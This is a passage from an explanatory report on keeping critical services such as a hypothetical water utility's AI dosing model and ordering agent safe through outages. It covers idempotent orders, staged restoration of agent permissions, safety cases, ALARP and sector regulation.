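Gruetzemacher supports this with argument and analogy, not trials. He does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, and he admits that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that a usable version needs much more work. These gaps matter because officials would have to estimate the damage from an incident they might not yet understand. He accepts that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive.

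### What a restored connection leaves unknown

On 12 November 2026, an outage left many Microsoft 365 customers without email. ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft describing it as a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The incident still illustrates a problem that any automated service can face after an outage.

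Microsoft recorded disruption from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A dormant fault had overloaded the servers that connect users to their email. As the servers came back, waiting traffic overloaded them again, and the usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change made months earlier. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes engineers working through the servers one group at a time, taking each server out of service, restarting it, applying a fix, restarting it again and putting it back. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November.

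Customers couldn't tell from that declaration which of their own tasks had finished. Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais* reports that Microsoft began its final report, on 20 November, by saying no email had been lost, but later in the report acknowledged that some delayed messages to personal Outlook.com mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days had expired before delivery. The senders received notices, but Microsoft didn't say how many messages expired. It found no lost business email.

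A message can arrive safely but too late to be useful. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) notes that people can regain access to a mailbox before its delayed messages arrive, and advises businesses to check important transactions against message records and application logs. At the utility, a two-day-old low-chlorine alarm could lead an engineer to close a works that is running normally. Each alarm should therefore show both when the event happened and when the message arrived, and the pump software should reject old commands.

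Records of manual work during an outage also have to be added to the electronic system afterwards. In Orange County, California, people applied for benefits on paper, which created a backlog at one centre, according to New University's *Microsoft 365 outage halted social services in Orange County* (2026). If the utility's operators write doses on paper and nobody enters them later, investigators and the model's supplier won't have them for the most informative hours of the storm.

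Systems can lose requests without showing an error message. In October 2026, a separate failure took hundreds of British doctors' websites offline after their provider ran into financial trouble. IBTimes UK's *Hundreds of NHS GP Websites Go Offline* (2026) reports that several practices warned patients that forms sent shortly before the outage might never have reached staff. Practices couldn't follow up forms they had never received, so they had to ask patients to make contact again.

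### How one order becomes two

Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's purchasing agent that loses its connection just after ordering supplies. The supplier has accepted the order, but the agent never gets the confirmation. The same could happen when the utility's agent orders chlorine:

| Time | What the agent does | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| 23:58 | Sends an order for ten tonnes | Accepts it and books a lorry |
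| 23:59 | Loses its connection and records "awaiting confirmation" | Sends a confirmation that never arrives |
| 00:20 | Reconnects and sends the order again | Books a second lorry |

The utility's limit of one delivery a day doesn't prevent this, because the second order falls on a new day.

A unique transaction identifier prevents a retried order from being placed twice. Before the first attempt, software outside the language model creates a code for the purchase, saves it and attaches it to the order. Every retry carries the same code. If the supplier's system has already accepted an order with that code, it sends back the original confirmation instead of booking another lorry. Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

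This works only if the supplier's system checks for the code. If the agent restarts, plans the task again and creates a new code, the supplier will treat the retry as a new purchase. An employee who phones in the order during the outage has to quote the original code. If a retry has the same code but is for 12 tonnes instead of 10, the supplier should reject it and ask which quantity is right.

The supplier also has to keep each code long enough. Suppose it keeps codes for 24 hours, and a customer sent an order just as the Microsoft outage began. A retry at the end of active impact would have arrived ten minutes before the code expired. A cautious customer who waited for Microsoft to declare the incident resolved, nearly 36 hours after it began, before retrying would have ordered twice.

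Some commands are safe to repeat without a code. "Set the dose to two milligrams per litre" has the same result however many times the pump receives it, but three copies of "Raise the dose by half a milligram" would raise it by one and a half. The utility should send its pumps absolute settings rather than increments.

### Returning permissions in stages

An identifier prevents duplicate orders, but it doesn't show whether the utility still wants the order. The flood may have passed, or the manager who approved the purchase may have cancelled it by telephone. Eurasia Review argues that an agent should therefore need current authorisation, even if it has saved an earlier approval.

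Suppose a storm leaves the agent with 40 unfinished tasks, and ten of them actually went through. If those tasks have no identifiers, retrying everything would duplicate ten, while cancelling everything would leave 30 undone. At three minutes each, an employee could check all 40 by telephone in two hours. The agent can help by preparing the list, but it shouldn't be able to act on it yet. Its permissions could return like this:

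| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alarms and write drafts | The logs and the independent chlorine monitor work normally |
| 2 | Compare unfinished tasks with outside records | Staff have marked every task as done, cancelled or still needed |
| 3 | Request crews and chlorine, with approval for each | One full shift passes without a duplicate or outdated request |
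| 4 | Order chlorine within the usual daily limit | One week passes without a wrong order |
| 5 | Restart dosing computers, one works an hour | None |

If the agent is still faulty, this order exposes the fault while the agent can do little damage. Protective systems also come first in this order because they can lag behind the service they protect. Clubic reports that during the Microsoft outage, a tool that removes malicious emails after delivery worked more slowly than usual because it lacked up-to-date threat information.

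The drawback is delay, so if chlorine is running low, staff may have to order it themselves before the agent reaches stage 3. The customer should still control the pace, even after the provider has recovered. According to Eurasia Review, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed for the weekend after the outage and reopened them one at a time after checks. Residents could still pay bills at the counter.

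### Whether exercises improve real recovery

techUK's *NHS announces next phase of supply chain engagement* (2026) reports that NHS England encourages its suppliers to hold board-level resilience exercises and regularly test their recovery plans. This recommendation doesn't show how much time these exercises save in a real outage.

The Microsoft outage offers only weak evidence on whether rehearsal helps. England's health service switched to other computer systems or paper records under what it called long-standing measures, according to Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that resilience plans were in place and he knew of no delays in the NHS. His opponent Rebecca Paul said at least 47 NHS trusts had reported difficulties, according to Quinn's *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk,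 minister claims*. These are political claims, and neither compares trusts that had practised with trusts that hadn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because organisations that hold exercises may also have more staff and better equipment.

Passing a few exercises is weak evidence of reliability. If a team passes five independent exercises in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 45%. The failure rate in a real emergency could be even higher, because responding at night in a storm is harder than rehearsing on a dry day.

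Tests can also miss the conditions that cause failures. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft's tests didn't reveal the fault because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful hardware. In ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna says the shortage of servers "had no impact on its own". Rehearsing that shortage alone might therefore not have revealed the problem.

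The case for exercises is stronger when they are used to find particular defects, such as a seized valve or a wrong telephone number. The utility could also test whether practice makes operators faster by giving extra practice to a randomly chosen half of its 20 trained operators, then timing all 20 in a surprise drill. That would only measure performance in drills, so the utility should also record how long each step takes in real failures and compare those times with its plan.

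## Showing that the protection is sufficient

Exercises, bench tests and dosing records each cover only part of the water utility's protection. Before managers let the dosing model run at all twelve works, they need to know whether the protection as a whole is sufficient. Engineers answer this question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

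### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case has a top-level claim about the system that is either true or false. Narrower claims support it, and each of those is supported by evidence, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that justifies the narrower claims from the evidence, and the top-level claim from the narrower ones. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates safety cases with an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising them around claims to the 1990s.

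One proposal is to make each step of the argument deductive wherever possible, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true. In many existing arguments, the narrower claims only suggest the broader one, which leaves room for doubts that nobody has written down.

They also want evidence that can tell a claim from its opposite. Suppose the supplier ran the dosing model through 40 recorded floods without a dangerous dose and then retrained it. Staff might cite that result to show that the retrained model is safe in floods. One measure of its weight is:

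(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) ÷ (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The old model's success is just as likely whether or not the retrained one is safe, so both probabilities might be 0.9 and the weight is zero. If the supplier reruns the floods with the retrained model, a clean result might have a probability of 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.1 if it isn't, which gives a weight of 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough grades such as low, medium and high are usually enough.

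### A short case for the dosing model

The utility's safety case could use the separate trip that closes a works when chlorine falls too low:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** at each works, under-treated water will enter the mains no more than once in 100 years | The three claims below |
| The model and the simple controller together will create a need for the trip at most once a year | No such event in three months at all twelve works, during the wet season |
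| When needed, the trip will close the outlet at least 99 times in 100 | 3,000 bench tests without a failure, and valve tests at every works every three months |
| No single fault can both cause a low dose and disable the trip | An inspection of sensors, sample pipes, power supplies and rooms |

If the trip is needed once a year and fails one time in 100 when needed, there will be one escape every 100 years on average. Three months at twelve works amount to three years at one works, and by the rule of three, three years without an event put the rate of need below one a year. The bench tests and valve tests together put the trip's failure rate below about 0.35%, so the claim of 1% leaves a margin. Multiplying the two rates assumes that failures are independent, so the case also depends on the claim about single faults.

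Checking whether the steps are deductive can expose a gap. If the top claim were that no unsafe water will enter the mains, the three supporting claims wouldn't be enough, because a trip that reacts to low chlorine won't stop an overdose. The utility can either narrow the top claim, as it has here, or add a claim about overdoses with its own evidence. The case should also state that it covers only the current version of the model and floods no larger than those on record.

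The top claim would be defeated by the doubt that a technician might calibrate every chlorine instrument at a works with the same faulty solution, so that the model cuts the dose and the trip leaves the outlet open. If this caused 5% of the dangerous events, under-treated water would escape 0.0595 times a year, or about once in 17 years, as in the earlier example of a flooded equipment room. The inspection in the table covered pipes, power and rooms but not calibration, so the utility has no evidence to rule this out. It needs to use separate batches of solution and check the calibration records before making the top claim.

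### How far to reduce a risk

An event expected once in 100 years at each works is expected about once in eight years across the utility, and a regulator may ask why the rate isn't lower. In Britain, the usual test is whether the operator has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may decline a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

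Suppose one escape of under-treated water would cost $2 million in illness and repairs. The utility could consider these precautions, again with invented prices:

| Precaution | Escapes avoided a year, all works | Value of those escapes | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate instruments with separate batches | 0.594 | $1.19 million | $60,000 |
| Fit a second trip at each works | 0.108 | $216,000 | $600,000 |
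| Fit a second trip in a new building at each works | 0.115 | $230,000 | $12 million |

The utility clearly has to change how it calibrates. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would rule out the second trip, which costs nearly three times what it saves. Under the ALARP test, the utility may still have to install it, because a factor of three isn't obviously a gross disproportion and the court set no numerical threshold. The utility could refuse the new buildings, which cost about 50 times what they save.

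The result depends on rates that nobody has measured well and on putting a price on illness. A second trip would also cause more needless closures, which drain the tanks, and the utility would have to subtract that harm from the benefit. ALARP still has an advantage over a fixed target, because it requires an operator who has met the target to keep looking for cheap improvements.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

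A safety case can satisfy every formal requirement and still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. This account comes from an extract of the official review, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

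The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published his review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in October 2009. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and writing the case became a "tick-box" exercise. In a later speech, published as Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he described a large amount of paperwork that called the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks.

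The usual criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them have often already decided to use the system, so they collect whatever supports that decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this criticism to AI developers who write safety cases for their own systems, and lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority among the likely distortions. The water utility has the same problem if the manager who bought the dosing model also writes its safety case, using tests that the supplier chose.

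Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, is a natural concern. They recommend that reviewers search for defeaters, or reasons why the case might fail, as systematically as engineers search for hazards. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the utility's inspection never covered calibration. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log in which the model's sensor and the trip's sensor both read 0.3 too high on the same morning.

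A reviewer can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. At the utility, a second team would try to show that under-treated water will escape more than once in 100 years, and would probably start by asking what the sensors share. The review ends when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can stay if the team has examined, recorded and deliberately accepted them.

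This reply is persuasive, because a team that had looked for reasons why the Nimrod was unsafe could not have relied on its 30 years in service. But a search for defeaters can also become a tick-box exercise if the same people carry it out and list only doubts they can easily answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater within the case itself, which is a reason to record who wrote each part. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes using language models to suggest defeaters and tests this on two case studies. That could add to the utility's list, but a model's failure to find another doubt is poor evidence that none exists.

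### Who should challenge the case

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US banking agencies, describes independent challenge as review by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A consultant paid by the supplier may have the expertise but lacks independence, and a junior engineer who can only send comments lacks standing. The water utility could ask a water-quality scientist from another utility to review the case, and agree in advance that the model won't run until that person's objections have been answered.

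Bloomfield and Rushby note that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. If the reviewer finds the shared calibration before the utility buys its sensors, the fix may be one extra line in the contract.

The challengers should include people who would have to operate the fallback. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Every security leader who answered expected their plants to keep running if the company's office computer systems were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Among 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% didn't know.

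The groups answered different questions and SANS surveyed fewer leaders than practitioners, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a safety case that relies on manual operation should not depend on what the leaders say. The leaders said plant managers, engineers and operators had to take part in only 58% of their discussion exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

### What banks must show

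An organisation's sector and country determine how much of this it has to do. Shelby separates rules about whether an AI system is fit to rely on from rules about whether a service keeps running when the AI system is unreliable.

Britain has binding rules of the second kind for financial firms, which must identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. According to Shelby, the transition period ended during 2025, and regulators apply the rules to AI as they do to any other technology. The Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write rules specifically for AI because the technology changes within months.

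In November 2024, British regulators published their rules for critical third parties, the shared suppliers they can oversee directly. Commentators expect the Treasury to designate large AI and cloud companies as critical third parties.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, classify and report incidents, test their resilience and oversee their suppliers. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as one of those computer systems, so a bank can't postpone this work until the EU's separate AI rules take effect.

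The United States has moved towards flexibility. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

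The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank owned the water utility's systems, the guidance would cover the dosing model but not the alarm assistant. The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such tools need. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

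A utility could still use some of the guidance's advice. It recommends examining risk across models as well as in each one, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. It also recommends validating models that a bank buys, even when the vendor withholds the code. The utility could do this by testing the supplier's dosing model on its own flood records.

### What energy and water operators must show

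The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) is also voluntary, as its disclaimer states. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system and to cover AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend testing on separate equipment before a trial on the live process. Each of these steps would supply evidence for the dosing model's safety case.

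The agencies acknowledge that operators can borrow little from existing standards. International technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. This favours an argument like the utility's, which relies on a trip that engineers can test and on only a modest claim about the model.

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write a more specific document, a profile that adapts its general advice on AI risk to operators of critical infrastructure. The profile is to cover predictable behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses performance gradually instead of stopping. One example in the note is a robot with redundant safety systems and a simple fail-safe controller,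 an arrangement similar to the utility's.

The concept note contains aims and a call for contributions, so an operator can't yet measure itself against it. The web page for NIST's *Concept Note*, last updated on 7 April 2026, has the note and a mailing list but no draft profile. In September, NIST published a draft revision of its general security guide for operational technology. The notice announcing the draft, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists expanded coverage of water and wastewater but doesn't mention AI.

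The duties in the EU AI Act, by contrast, will be binding. The Act classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 14 requires human oversight, including, where appropriate, a way to halt the system in a safe state.

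These duties were due in August 2026, but Shelby explains that an agreement reached in May deferred them to December 2027 for critical-infrastructure uses. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Whether the dosing model counts as a safety component is also open to argument. A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components in infrastructure as protecting people or equipment without being necessary for the system to function. A supplier could argue that the dosing model falls outside this definition because it is part of normal treatment, even though its failure could make people ill.

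Some operators lack the basic facts for a safety case. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers another SANS survey, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation or process control. Among AI systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the controls, and respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. The AI company, the cloud host and the equipment vendor each know part of the arrangement, but none documents all of it. An operator without this information has to find out what the AI can do before making any claim about its safety.

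### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers. Their target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far stricter than the utility's. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI in small steps. It distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. An approval is much harder to interpret for learning AI because the system may later behave differently from the version that was approved.

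The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also takes a gradual approach. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Neither document provides a way to bypass existing aircraft rules.

In Britain, a nuclear operator needs a safety case to hold its licence and must reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI that tie the amount of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to how much the AI does without a person. By that standard, the alarm assistant would need far less evidence if it only wrote summaries than if it could restart dosing computers itself.

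### What carries over from one sector to another

The sectors differ most in what they can do after an error:

| Sector | What operators can do after a wrong output | Consequence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Often reverse the payment or compensate the customer | Fast detection and correction can count as protection |
| Water | Close a works for a few hours, but not recall water from the taps | Protection has to act before water leaves the works |
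| Electricity | Disconnect equipment, which may disturb the rest of the grid | The case has to include effects on other operators |
| Aviation | Keep flying until the aircraft can land | A fallback has to control the aircraft, not just stop it |
| Nuclear power | Shut down the reactor, but continue cooling the fuel | Cooling has to survive the fault that caused the shutdown |

Independent challenge transfers to all of them with little change, and so does the British practice of testing an important service against severe but plausible scenarios, because neither depends on what the service delivers. The utility could adopt both next month, although it would have to replace a bank's scenarios with its own, such as a flood during a cloud outage.

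The US banking guidance accepts that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits and closer monitoring. That can be reasonable when the bank can review the decisions afterwards and correct them. It doesn't extend to the utility's dosing model, because the utility might discover a mistake only when customers got sick. The utility could safely let an unvalidated model calculate doses while the simple controller runs the pump.

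The utility can only partly follow aviation's practice of freezing a design before approval. Freezing the dosing model would keep the safety case valid for longer, but the river keeps changing, so a frozen model can become wrong. The utility would need to schedule retraining and run a new set of flood tests each time. It also can't build up evidence as airlines do from a thousand nearly identical aircraft, because it has only twelve treatment works, on rivers that may behave differently.

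Emergency shutdowns are common in nuclear power and chemical plants, but a water utility can rely on one only until its storage tanks run out. In this respect a waterworks is more like an aircraft, which has to keep operating until it lands. The utility therefore needs at least as much evidence that the simple controller will keep treated water flowing as it needs that the emergency shutdown will work.

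### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of binding rules argue that operators are building AI into services faster than they are learning to protect them. Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, leading to cyber threats that utilities still struggle with. Pendleton and colleagues want resilience measures now, while AI investment is strong enough to pay for them, because changing course later may cost too much. This argument is mainly about timing, so it supports binding rules to the extent that operators would otherwise wait.

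Water customers usually can't change supplier, so competition won't stop a utility from skimping on its fallback. The benefits of a fallback are also invisible until it is needed. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group whose members include companies that sell security for industrial systems, wants Congress and the administration to act. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations on basic security, AI-enabled defence and resilience during disruption.

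The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security…*, reports that the coalition's recommendations include stronger requirements for vendors to design products securely, protection for old equipment that nobody can update, and better funding for poorer operators. The coalition also cites the SANS finding on manual operation. Its members would gain business from such rules, but that doesn't make the finding less worrying.

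In October the coalition also asked CISA for a binding directive on OT that federal agencies own. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) lists the coalition's reasons, including recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords, no passwords, or internet connections they should never have had, which are simple faults that a rule could prohibit. However, the directive wouldn't bind a city's water utility, and the attacks aren't evidence about AI failures.

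Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure (ARI, 2026). These measures concern the companies that supply AI and could help with the problem of shared providers in sectors other than finance.

The first argument for flexible guidance is that AI systems change quickly. A rule written for a dosing model that produces one number might be useless for an agent that orders chemicals. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but prefers flexible thresholds based on outcomes, and warns that rigid checklists soon become obsolete.

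Small operators may be unable to comply. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, found that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risk. A regulator may lack resources too. The Cipher Brief's *The urgent cyber threat that few in Washington understand* reports that, according to experts, the US Environmental Protection Agency has far too few staff to support tens of thousands of utilities. It also reports that the water industry and Republican-led states defeated the agency's first attempt at cyber regulation.

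Industry groups offer voluntary alternatives. The Internet Security Alliance (2026) recommends that energy companies share reusable designs, that boards demand evidence, and that the government expand voluntary testing, following the example of an Energy Department programme. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which represents large companies, has issued its own guidance for chief executives. Its announcement, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* (Business News This Week), makes the fair point that hurried upgrades can themselves interrupt a service. Shared designs would save small utilities money, but utilities that copied the same design would also share its faults.

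Voluntary guidance can become binding without a new law. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors already have to apply some NIST publications that began as general guidance. It says NIST's draft on AI data centre security could enter contracts the same way. The water utility could likewise make the December 2025 guidance binding on the dosing model's supplier by writing it into their contract.

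The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a rule can set the required outcome and let each operator choose the method. British financial firms must stay within their impact tolerances, but the regulators don't prescribe a model, a provider or a type of fallback. A similar rule for water could require every utility to show in an annual exercise that it can supply safe water for 48 hours without AI. Small utilities would need money and perhaps a shared team of reviewers. Large utilities could choose whether to meet the requirement with more operators, simpler controllers or bigger tanks.

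Even such a rule would need careful wording. The utility's 20 trained operators could run all twelve works by hand for 48 hours if the control room were working, but they would be too few to staff every works if the same fault also disabled the network. The utility would therefore meet a rule that required only 48 hours "without AI", but not one that also required it to operate without the network.
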